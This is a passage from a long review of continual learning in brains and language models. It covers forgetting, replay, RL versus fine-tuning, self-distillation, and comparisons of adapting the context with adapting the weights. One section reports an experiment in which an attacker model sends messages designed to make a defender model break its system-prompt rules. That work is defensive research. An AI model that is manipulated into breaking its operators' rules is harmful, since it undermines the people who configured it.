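| Striatal gate | Surprise about a reward | About a second | Recently active synapses | Until it fades or later rewards change it | One person's, for that person |
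| Test-time training on text | Errors in predicting the text | About 1,000 tokens | Some MLP layers | One document | One text, for work on that text |
| Layers at several speeds | Incoming text | Different for each layer | Layers with different update speeds | Longer in slower layers | One stream of text, for later work on it |
| Reinforcement on one problem | A score | 512 attempts | A LoRA adapter | One problem | Attempts at that problem, for its solution |
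| Majority vote | Agreement between attempts | 64 attempts per question | The model's weights | As long as the developer keeps the new weights | Attempts at a set of questions, for any later user |
| SDPO on hard questions | Feedback in words | 16 attempts | The model's weights | Tested on one question only | Attempts at one question, for that question |
| Online Experiential Learning | Lessons from play | At least 1,280 samples | The model's weights | Across rounds | Many games, for any later user |
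| Latent memories | Agreement between attempts | Ten updates after the answer | 20 added vectors | Until someone deletes them | One problem, for similar problems |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A document | One pass | A LoRA adapter | As long as someone keeps it | One document, for questions about it |

Latent memories resemble striatal learning most closely in timing, because the model learns after each problem and keeps the result. But the model learns from its agreement with itself instead of from the outcome, so it can't discover that it was confidently wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method uses real outcomes but doesn't use the adapted weights afterwards. Online Experiential Learning keeps what it learns from the game's responses, but it updates the weights only after collecting many games. None of these experiments combined real outcomes, an update after each experience and a change that lasted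 into new tasks.

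## Keeping old abilities while learning new ones

If a model kept changing its weights after every outcome, learning something new could damage abilities it already had, because many abilities depend on the same weights. McCloskey and Cohen named this problem catastrophic forgetting in 1989, according to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*.

### Two tasks and one shared weight

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to try small cases. Its output should be +1 for sums of long series, where small cases help, and −1 for puzzles about chickens and rabbits, where equations are quicker. The output is *s* + *a* for a sum and *s* + *b* for a puzzle, so both kinds of problem share the weight *s*. All three weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes the two weights involved by equal amounts until the output is right.

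| Stage | *s* | *a* | *b* | Output for sums (target +1) | Output for puzzles (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on sums | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| After training on puzzles | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| After sums again | 0.13 | 0.88 | −0.75 | 1.00 | −0.63 |
| After puzzles again | −0.06 | 0.88 | −0.94 | 0.81 | −1.00 |

Training on sums raises the shared weight *s*, while training on puzzles lowers it from 0.50 to −0.25. The output for sums then drops from 1 to 0.25, because puzzle training doesn't penalise errors on sums. The network can solve both tasks perfectly with *s* = 0, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Each round of alternating between the tasks brings the weights closer to this solution, so a learner that keeps practising old examples can avoid most of the loss.

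A smaller learning rate would also slow the forgetting, but it would slow the new learning too. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it becomes worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on one pair of categories after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The pairs were about equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Networks got up to 88 percent right on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

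The researchers found the same problem in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk with PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the task never changed. After 20 million steps it failed every time. Most of the network's units had become almost inactive. Resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step largely prevented the problem. Penalising large weights also largely prevented it in some tests.

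In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, for up to 48 rounds. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved. Learning the other languages at first helped most models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at learning it. The smallest model started to decline after the first round, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh.

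They estimate that doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with 7 billion weights would start to decline after roughly 9 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation from small models, and the measured effects were mostly small. But the three smallest models also declined when all eight languages were mixed, so abrupt changes of task can't be the only cause.

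### Fast storage and slow learning in the brain

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly, who later co-developed PBWM, proposed that the brain reduces forgetting by using two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores an episode quickly, while the cortex changes only a little each time. Later, the hippocampus reactivates the episode among others, and the cortex learns from the mixture. In the tiny network, this would be like alternating between sums and puzzles in small steps instead of finishing one before starting the other.

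Sparse activity also reduces interference, because memories share fewer cells. If each memory used a random 2 percent of the cells in a region, two memories would share only 2 percent of their cells, compared with half if each used half the region. But less overlap also makes it harder to learn what experiences have in common. If the tiny network had no shared weight, it would never forget, but practice on sums would teach it nothing about puzzles. This is a good reason to have both a sparse, fast system and a slower one with more overlap.

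Researchers can observe the reactivation, called replay, in rats. Some hippocampal cells fire at particular places in a maze, then fire again during rest or sleep, in the same or reverse order but much faster. *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* describes experiments in which interrupting the bursts of activity that accompany replay impaired spatial learning, and lengthening them improved it. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, found that sleeping rats replayed a track more often if they had run more laps on it, and less often if it was familiar.

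These protections are only partial, since people still forget. The cortex gradually takes over practised skills from the basal ganglia, which may also protect some habits.

### Replay that reaches the striatum

Replay matters for reinforcement if it reaches the circuits that learn from reward. Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues (2009) found in *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information* that during sleep, the hippocampus reactivated information about places shortly before the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum) reactivated information about rewards.

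In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025), Roscow, Howe and colleagues asked whether replay favours rewards or surprises. Six rats looked for sugar in a maze with three arms, which gave sugar on 75, 50 and 25 percent of valid visits. A reward in the worst arm was more surprising than one in the best, though no larger. The researchers later made the best arm more likely to give sugar and the worst arm less likely, and finally swapped the two.

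Researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model to rats' choices over 22 sessions and added simulated replay between sessions. Replay improved the model's predictions when it favoured events with large prediction errors, but not when events were replayed at random or when it favoured those with high expected rewards.

In three other rats, the researchers recorded from the hippocampus and ventral striatum during the task and the rest period afterwards. The pairs of striatal cells that reactivated most strongly at rest had fired more after a less expected reward. This is good evidence that prediction errors influence what the striatum replays, but the groups were small, and the recordings don't show that any synapse changed during rest.

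It is less clear what dopamine does during replay. In *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience*, Gomperts, Kloosterman and Wilson (2015) found that many reward-responsive cells in the ventral tegmental area, which supplies dopamine to the ventral striatum, were active in coordination with hippocampal replay while rats rested awake. But according to *Natural VTA activity during NREM sleep influences future exploratory behavior*, cells in this area tend to be quiet in non-REM sleep, when much of the replay during sleep occurs. This is speculation, but if dopamine does reinforce replayed events, the speed of replay could provide another way to learn from late rewards. A choice and a reward ten seconds apart in the maze might be a fraction of a second apart in replay, which is short enough for the striatum's eligibility trace.

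Brains therefore learn offline as well as when rewards arrive, so their learning differs from batch training in degree and schedule. A rat can act, rest and replay its experience within an hour, and a person sleeps every night, whereas a developer may train a reasoning model for weeks and then leave its weights unchanged for months. A brain's offline learning also draws on recent experience rather than a prepared collection of tasks.

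### Why reinforcement forgets less than imitation

How much a language model forgets depends partly on how it learns. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies given answers. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, with dozens of settings, and then tested its older abilities. Among models that reached the same level of skill on the new task, those trained with GRPO had forgotten much less.

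The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new, old) = Σ new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly by method A 70 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent, and gets it wrong the other 20 percent. Reinforcement that favours correct answers, whichever method they use, would raise A to 87.5 percent and B to 12.5 percent, a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22. Supervised training on examples that all use method B would move the model to 100 percent B, a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.3. Both models would now answer correctly, but the second would have diverged about ten times as much from the original.

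In a small image experiment, the version of divergence above explained 93 percent of the variation in forgetting, and a version with the old and new probabilities swapped explained 96 percent. In the language models, divergence explained 71 percent. When the researchers trained the image network on supervised labels chosen to minimize divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement, so reinforcement's advantage doesn't come from rewards as such. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that the advantage comes mainly from training on the model's own attempts, and that slightly outdated attempts can work too.

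Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal don't know why a larger divergence disrupts old abilities, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. The pattern also implies a limit on how well a model can keep old abilities, because it can't stay close to its old behaviour if the new task requires something very different.

A model's own answers are also useful for replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes the model's own answers to earlier tasks into later training. In the hardest case, ordinary training on one task after another lowered the score on earlier tasks by 13.93. The drop was 0.65 with a 10 percent replay budget and 2.29 with a 1 percent budget.

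### Learning from demonstrations

Many tasks have example answers but no automatic check. For these, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same idea as SDPO in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, but show the teacher copy of the model a demonstration instead of feedback. The student copy doesn't see the demonstration. It still learns from its own answers, which keeps it closer to its original behaviour.

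A model with 7 billion weights learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, and largely kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended:

| Method | Direct questions fully correct | Indirect questions correct |
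|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed weights, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Having the article in context still worked best, although self-distillation came close without it.

Self-distillation also helped a reasoning model learn from medical answers that didn't include reasoning, raising its accuracy from 31.2 to 43.7 percent. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy to 23.5 percent and made its responses about 30 percent shorter, probably because the model was copying the short answers.

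Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a 3-billion-weight model, which was poor at learning from the demonstration in context. Some forgetting remained, and the method didn't work well for teaching a model to write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so. Student models also sometimes wrote "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because they had learned to do this from the teacher.

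### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, limit forgetting by changing very few weights. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a small number. When a new fact arrives, the program scores each slot:

score = share of current uses × log[ / (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

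The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary text. A slot that every batch uses scores log(1,001/1,001), or zero, so it doesn't change. For a slot that only nine batches use, the logarithm is about 4.6. The program updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else fixed.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts, one at a time, and tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 percent when they trained all the weights, by 71 percent with a LoRA adapter, and by only 11 percent with sparse updates. With sparse updates, it learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods. The results were similar when it learned from 1,824 chunks of Wikipedia articles.

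This resembles the brain's sparse activity, because different facts mostly change different slots. But the tests covered only factual knowledge. A way of thinking may be useful because it applies to many problems, which would make it harder to confine to a few slots. The original method also requires a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to already trained models and again finds little forgetting.

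### Fast-Slow Training

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, combines changes in context with changes in weights. In its method, Fast-Slow Training, the prompts are "fast weights" and the model's parameters are "slow weights".

1. The model attempts a sample of problems using the current prompts.
2. Another language model reads the attempts, including the errors, and suggests changes to the prompts. For a task about predicting a program's output, it added a warning never to make up numbers.
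3. The software keeps four or eight prompts that work well on different problems.
4. The model makes several attempts at each new problem, divided equally among the prompts. Reinforcement compares these attempts and updates the weights.
5. After six updates, the cycle starts again with the improved model.

The researchers tested this mainly on a model with 8 billion weights. The method matched the best result of reinforcement alone in a third as many steps on two tasks, predicting program outputs and finding Wikipedia articles to check a claim, and in 1.4 times fewer steps on mathematics. The claim of up to three times the sample efficiency comes from these step counts, which leave out the extra attempts needed to improve the prompts. With those attempts included, the reduction was 51 percent on the first two tasks and 16 percent on mathematics.

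At the same level of reward, the model's KL divergence from the original was up to 70 percent lower. This advantage did not appear on mathematics, perhaps because that model was worse at following instructions in its prompts.

Good prompts can also produce successes for reinforcement to build on. In a path-finding puzzle, a smaller model failed all 16 attempts at each of 50 problems, so there were no successes to reinforce. Reinforcement alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, while Fast-Slow Training started to succeed after about 50. Similarly, in Collins's account of human learning, working memory finds the right response and a slower habit copies it.

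Drifting less also seemed to preserve plasticity. After reinforcement on mathematics, the model's accuracy on the Wikipedia task stayed near zero for 400 steps, whereas after Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, it learned the task almost as well as the original model. Reinforcement may therefore protect old abilities well but leave a model bad at learning new ones.

In another test, the model learned the Wikipedia task, program outputs and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. Final accuracy on program outputs was 40.6 percent with Fast-Slow Training and 20.4 percent with reinforcement alone. Replaying old tasks or penalising drift didn't help. But optimising a prompt once at the start of each task raised that accuracy to 34.2 percent, so much of the benefit came from having a good prompt. Every method kept about the same accuracy on the Wikipedia task, so this experiment provides evidence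 about learning new tasks but not about forgetting.

In Fast-Slow Training, as in the two-speed account of the brain, a fast system handles the details of a task while a slow one changes less. But the hippocampus can store a single episode, whereas each round of prompt improvement used hundreds of attempts. The prompts are also general instructions rather than records of particular events.

The larger difference is that the brain's fast system is supposed to teach the slow one, whereas in Fast-Slow Training the weights can stay dependent on the prompts. On program outputs, the trained model scored 43.1 percent with its prompt but 25.1 percent without it, below the 38.1 percent from reinforcement alone. The weights may have drifted less partly because they learned less. When the researchers tried to move the prompts' benefits into the weights by self-distillation, the model improved but did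 clearly worse than with the full method.

### How long the tests have lasted

The longest sequences have used small networks or simple facts:

| Experiment | Learner | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | Image networks | 5,000 pairs of categories |
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | Language models with up to 314 million weights | 384 blocks of text, from eight repeating languages |
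| Lin and colleagues | Language model with 1.3 billion weights | 1,824 chunks of text |
| Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues | Language model with 7 billion weights | 3 skills |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Language models with 4 and 8 billion weights | 6 small tasks with the smaller model, 3 larger ones with the other |

Someone who learned one new skill a month from age 20 to 70 would learn 600, and might go years without using some of them. Three or six tasks are few by comparison. In the six-task experiment, the researchers tested the model only on the task it was currently learning, so the result doesn't show whether it remembered the earlier ones. The longest sequence of reasoning tasks used to test both learning and retention in these experiments had three tasks.

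## Experiments that compare adapting the context with adapting the weights

Fast-Slow Training improved prompts and weights together, but most studies test only one of them, and each study uses its own tasks and feedback. This makes it hard to tell which works better for learning during use. In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, compared the two on the same tasks in the same order.

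### One stream of tasks for every method

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. It worked on 109 tasks in four environments. It fixed bugs in a Python library, did everyday jobs in simulated apps, measured temperatures and melting points in a text-based laboratory, and repaired faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in the same environment have a lot in common, so an agent that learns how the library or the database is organised can use that knowledge in later tasks.

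Each task went as follows:

1. The agent made 16 attempts, all with the same context and weights. The share that succeeded was its score for the task.
2. The software then used the results to add an attempt to the context, to update a LoRA adapter, or to do both.
3. The agent made 16 more attempts at the same task for practice, without a score, and the software adapted it again. (The SDPO versions had two practice rounds.)
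4. The agent moved on to the next task with everything it had kept.

Agents were scored on each task before practicing it, so they could improve only by using what they had learned from earlier tasks. They never saw a correct solution or received help from a stronger model.

The context versions stored whole attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens of them. The researchers tried four policies for choosing which attempts to keep. On average, the best was to keep one successful attempt per task and stop adding more once the space was full. The weight versions used either GRPO or the self-distillation method SDPO. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over five random task orders:

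| Environment | Tasks | No adaptation | SDPO | GRPO | Best context policy | Same policy with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 22 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Apps | 21 | 57.7 | 44.8 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 22 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database | 44 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean of the four | | 28.8 | 27.1 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

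Stored experience helped much more than weight updates. GRPO alone raised the mean by 8.2 percentage points, and the best context policy raised it by 20.6. Adding GRPO to that policy raised the mean by another 2.2 points, a small gain given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3.

GRPO helped more with a policy that also stored failed attempts, raising the mean from 43.5 to 49.8 percent and improving the result in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. But the best context policy achieved about the same mean with fixed weights, so choosing better memories helped roughly as much as training.

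The database was the only environment where GRPO alone did as well as the best context policy. It also had about twice as many tasks as the others, so weight updates may need longer task streams before they help much. In two further environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, adding GRPO to stored experience raised scores by 6.4 and 4.3 points respectively, though the researchers tried only one task order in each.

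### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also counted what the agents did. Agents with stored experience almost stopped looking up documentation in the apps, spent fewer turns reading code in the bug-fixing tasks, and looked around the laboratory less. These reductions make sense because the agents had already seen how the environments worked.

But agents with stored experience also skipped steps that depended on the task at hand. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a repaired query without running anything first. On the last task in one stream, none of the 16 attempts with stored experience tested a query, whereas all 16 did with GRPO alone or with no adaptation. (Testing didn't help on this occasion. Every attempt failed, because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task hadn't specified.)

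When the researchers added GRPO to stored experience, agents still made few lookups but did more checking. They went back to running queries before submitting them. They also more often ran the same test before and after changing code, read back data they had changed, and inspected a substance while heating or cooling it. SDPO didn't consistently produce this combination.

GRPO's comparison of attempts within a group may explain this. If attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often than those in which it doesn't, GRPO makes checking more likely. A context policy that stores one successful attempt doesn't make this comparison, so it may well store one that succeeded by luck without checking, and the agent may then imitate it.

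Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that SDPO may fail to restore checking because its teacher copy can already see a successful attempt or the feedback. The teacher then has less need to explore, and the student may learn to skip exploration too. Their SDPO versions also took only three update steps per task, while GRPO took eight, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to SDPO.

### Splitting an electricity bill

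The last task in one stream of app tasks illustrates the difference. The agent had to find last month's electricity bill and use the payment app Venmo to request an equal share from each roommate. The payer also had to cover a share, so the $119 bill was split four ways and each of the three roommates owed $29.75.

| Version | Successful attempts | Attempts that read back the data after the last change | What happened in the first attempt |
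|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 6 of 16 | 0% | Found only one roommate after more than 30 turns and asked for $59.50 |
| Stored experience | 10 of 16 | 6% | Found all three roommates by turn 6, asked each for $31.25 and submitted |
| Stored experience with GRPO | 16 of 16 | 44% | Calculated $29.75, verified all three requests and submitted |
| Stored experience with SDPO | 0 of 16 | 20% | Asked for $29.75, but from siblings instead of roommates |

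With stored experience, the agent found the bill and the roommates much faster, but it still requested the wrong amount, $31.25, which is a quarter of $125 rather than of $119. The version with GRPO was nearly as fast, and it used the saved turns to calculate the share and verify the requests.

All 16 attempts with GRPO succeeded, but only 7 of them read back the data, so this check can't explain every success. The example also doesn't represent GRPO's overall effect in the same stream, where the success rate across all 21 tasks hardly changed, from 76.8 percent without GRPO to 77.1 percent with it.

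Even so, this study is the closest available test of whether reinforcement during use changes how a model thinks as well as what it knows. Its main evidence for a change in thinking is that the two kinds of behaviour changed separately. The agents became more careful about the current task, but they still made few lookups because they kept using what they knew about the environment.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested some of the final agents with either the stored experience or the adapter removed. On the bug-fixing tasks, one agent succeeded 43.8 percent of the time with both, 32.1 percent with the adapter alone and 23.6 percent with the stored experience alone. The agent had therefore learned something in its weights that didn't depend on the stored text. But it had already practised these tasks, so it could have been remembering particular fixes.

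The results are reasonable evidence that reinforcement changed the agent's working habits, but only indirect evidence about its reasoning, because the researchers measured its actions and ran the model in "non-thinking" mode, which leaves out the long chain of thought. They also didn't force agents to check or stop them from checking, so they can't say whether checking caused the improvement.

### A case where weight updates won

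In *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that weight updates beat stored examples by a wide margin. The CLaaS system trains a model while it works. It learns from one attempt at each task because real use rarely allows the repeated attempts that GRPO needs.

The defender model, Qwen3-8B, had to follow several complex rules in its system prompt while an attacker model sent messages designed to make it break them. The attacker adapted its messages during each conversation and as the defender improved. Without any training, the defender followed the rules 54.3 percent of the time on the original prompts and 27.2 percent of the time against the attacker.

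There were 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20. After each block, the researchers tested the model on all five. The table gives success rates in percent, with forgetting in percentage points:

| Method | Later blocks, before training on them | Loss on earlier blocks | All blocks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| Examples in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
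| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

REINFORCE++ is a reinforcement algorithm that, like PPO, can learn from single attempts. The final scores include scenarios the model had trained on, so the first column better measures what carried over to new ones. It is also closer to what Mirtaheri and colleagues measured. SDPO still reached more than twice the success rate of examples in context.

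CLaaS depends on a replay buffer of recent attempts and their rewards. While the agent works on new scenarios, a separate process repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer and updates a LoRA adapter, which the running model then loads. One conversation can therefore contribute to many updates, which partly makes up for having only one attempt per scenario. Replay in the hippocampus may similarly let a rat learn more than once from a single run through a maze.

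Old attempts become less useful because they came from an earlier version of the model. The system corrects for this with probability ratios, as PPO and GRPO do, but the correction works less well as the model changes. With REINFORCE++, the researchers compared discarding attempts after 1, 5, 25 or 50 updates. Performance improved as the limit rose to 25, but training became unstable at 50. SDPO could use attempts up to 50 updates old, which may be one reason it learned more from the same conversations.

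### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Mirtaheri and colleagues | Fallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Useful thing to learn | How an environment works and how to act in it | How to keep to rules under pressure |
| Tasks in a stream | 21 to 44 | 100 |
| Attempts per task | 32 with GRPO, 48 with SDPO | 1 |
| Updates for which an attempt was available | 4 with GRPO, 1 with SDPO | Up to 25, or 50 with SDPO |
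| Source of tasks | A fixed set in random order | An attacker that kept adapting |
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B |

The most important difference is probably the kind of task. A stored attempt can show an agent which function to call or which table to query. Resisting manipulation is more like a habit. The model broke rules that were already in its context window, so adding more text may not have solved the problem. The attacker's next message would also differ from any stored example.

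Differences in feedback could explain why SDPO came last in one study and first in the other. The adversarial task had no environment to explore, so a teacher that already had the feedback couldn't train the student to skip exploration. CLaaS also reused each attempt for many updates, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues' version used each batch once.

The length of the stream is a less convincing explanation. CLaaS had more tasks but far fewer attempts, 100 against 704 (22 × 32) for GRPO on the bug-fixing tasks, so the weight updates did better with less experience. The quality of the context versions may matter more. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that the choice of stored attempts could change the mean by six points, and a different choice of examples might also have helped in the adversarial task. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary one factor at a time, for example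 by running both sets of methods on both sets of tasks.

### New domains, changed facts and unreliable rewards

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also finds that the best method depends on what changes. It tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, again without a long chain of thought. The methods rewrote prompts, trained on examples, used reinforcement, or compressed documents into small sets of trained numbers. Unlike the agents in the other two studies, the model trained between stages on data the researchers had prepared.

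In the first test, the model learned from 500 examples each of tool use, financial questions and biology questions, in that order. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, improved accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only self-distillation ended with all three scores at or above their starting values. The compression methods showed little steady improvement.

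The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to learn 500 changes at each stage without damaging its knowledge of unchanged facts. The researchers scored its answers from 0 to 1.

- GEPA learned the most changes, reaching 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.
- Self-distillation struggled with the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.
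- GRPO gained less than GEPA, an average of 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, but it was the only weight-update method that improved on changed facts without getting worse on the others.

The study's version of self-distillation helps explain these results. In the original method, the teacher is shown a correct demonstration. Here the teacher was the model from the previous stage, so training pulled the student back towards its old answers. This should protect old skills, but it is a poor way to replace outdated facts. The study's "SDPO" learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which makes it a different algorithm from the one in the Apple and CLaaS experiments. Its scores therefore can't settle the disagreement between those experiments.

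In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. Training with GRPO made the model less accurate on both past and future years. A careful analysis can still lead to a wrong prediction, and GRPO then makes that analysis less likely next time. Self-distillation, which changes the model more conservatively, raised accuracy on future years from roughly 50 percent to about 62 percent. Most of the evidence in favour of GRPO comes from tasks with a reliable automatic check, and this test suggests that its advantage could disappear when outcomes depend heavily on luck.

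### Puzzles the model had never seen

None of these results clearly separates a general skill from knowledge of one environment. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) describes a test that does. It uses ARC puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Over 200 rounds, each of 25 puzzles appears eight times with new grids, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. Wrong answers and requests for worked examples both count towards a limit for each round. Afterwards, the researchers stop all learning and test the system on new grids from the same puzzles and on 100 puzzles it has never seen.

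Notes gave Qwen3.5-9B no measurable advantage on the unseen puzzles, even when a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote them. Notes helped with familiar puzzles when both models had detailed instructions to write, test and save a program for each rule. Qwen then used 34 percent less of its budget than it did without memory.

Training the weights helped with both. As Qwen worked, GLM wrote what it would have done in the same situation, and the researchers trained Qwen to imitate these replies. On the unseen puzzles, Qwen used 29 percent less of its budget. It solved 47 to 52 of the 100 in each test, up from 13 to 26 before training.

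Part of this improvement came from learning to operate the agent software, which the untrained model handled badly. But expert instructions raised the untrained model's score only to between 22 and 33, so training probably also made Qwen better at the puzzles themselves. This is stronger evidence for a transferable skill than the Apple study's results on familiar tasks.

However, Qwen learned by imitating a stronger model, not from reward. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement and self-distillation without a stronger model, but both failed. Their experiment shows that weight updates during use can teach a general skill that notes didn't, but it doesn't show that a model can learn that skill from its own successes and failures.

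### Raw history as the method to beat

These experiments all used small models, mostly with 8 or 9 billion weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger commercial models, but only with methods that leave the weights fixed. The benchmark has six series of tasks, including repairing software, playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecasting furniture sales. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change data formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

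Each system does every task twice, once with its experience from earlier tasks and once without. The main measure of learning is:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 percent. Measuring gain this way prevents a strong model from looking like a good learner just because it started with a high score.

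Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4 percent, with its full history in context. With a notepad instead, it gained 18.2 percent. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 percent with raw history, at $18 per run, and 8.6 percent with ACE, which maintains a written playbook, at $63 per run. But with Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short memories, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2 percent, about the same as with raw history.

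Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, with slightly different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with raw history remained first by reward, and its gain of 24.1 percent tied with the coding agent Claude Code's. Mem0 was now ahead of raw history for GPT-5.4, by 22.4 to 18.9 percent. Raw history is therefore a strong baseline, but it doesn't beat every memory system. The leaderboard included none of the newest flagship models, which may learn better from their context.

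In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) describes some surprisingly simple failures. One agent concluded from its feedback that a sales forecast was too high, lowered it, and then concluded that the new one was too low. It went back to the first forecast instead of choosing something in between. Another agent dismissed useful definitions in its notepad as belonging to a different study. Both agents had the information they needed but used it badly, the kind of problem that GRPO seemed to reduce in the Apple study.

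Asawa accepts that these series may be too short to show the limits of raw history. Longer histories also take more computation to process. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that agents with adapted weights needed 62.6 percent fewer input tokens on a writing task, and 88.3 percent fewer on data visualisation, than agents with adapted contexts. The benchmark's developers plan to add longer series and methods that update weights, which would allow a comparison on harder tasks than those in the Apple study.

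None of these experiments compares the systems with human learners. Snorkel AI says work on human baselines is under way for some of the benchmark's tasks. The database series would suit this comparison well, because researchers could count how many queries a data engineer needs on the first question, on the twentieth, and just after the tables change.

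## Reinforcing a deployed model with its users' reactions

In those experiments, the researchers chose the tasks. Cursor, the company behind the code-completion model Cursor Tab, has instead trained a larger model, Composer, on how its customers react to real work. Composer is an agent that reads a programmer's files, edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method, which is the best-documented exception to the practice of keeping a model's weights fixed after release.

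### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, like most developers of coding models, first trains Composer in simulated programming environments. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Another model can play the user, but only imperfectly. Real-time RL instead trains Composer on the reactions of real users.

Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug in a calendar app.

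1. The current checkpoint of Composer edits the code. The programmer is using Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.
2. The editor records the reaction. The programmer might keep the edit, undo it, or write back that the bug is still there.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens from such sessions and converts the reactions into rewards.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of response that users liked more probable.
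5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and the next reactions are to that version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps the training on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that learning from reactions to older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

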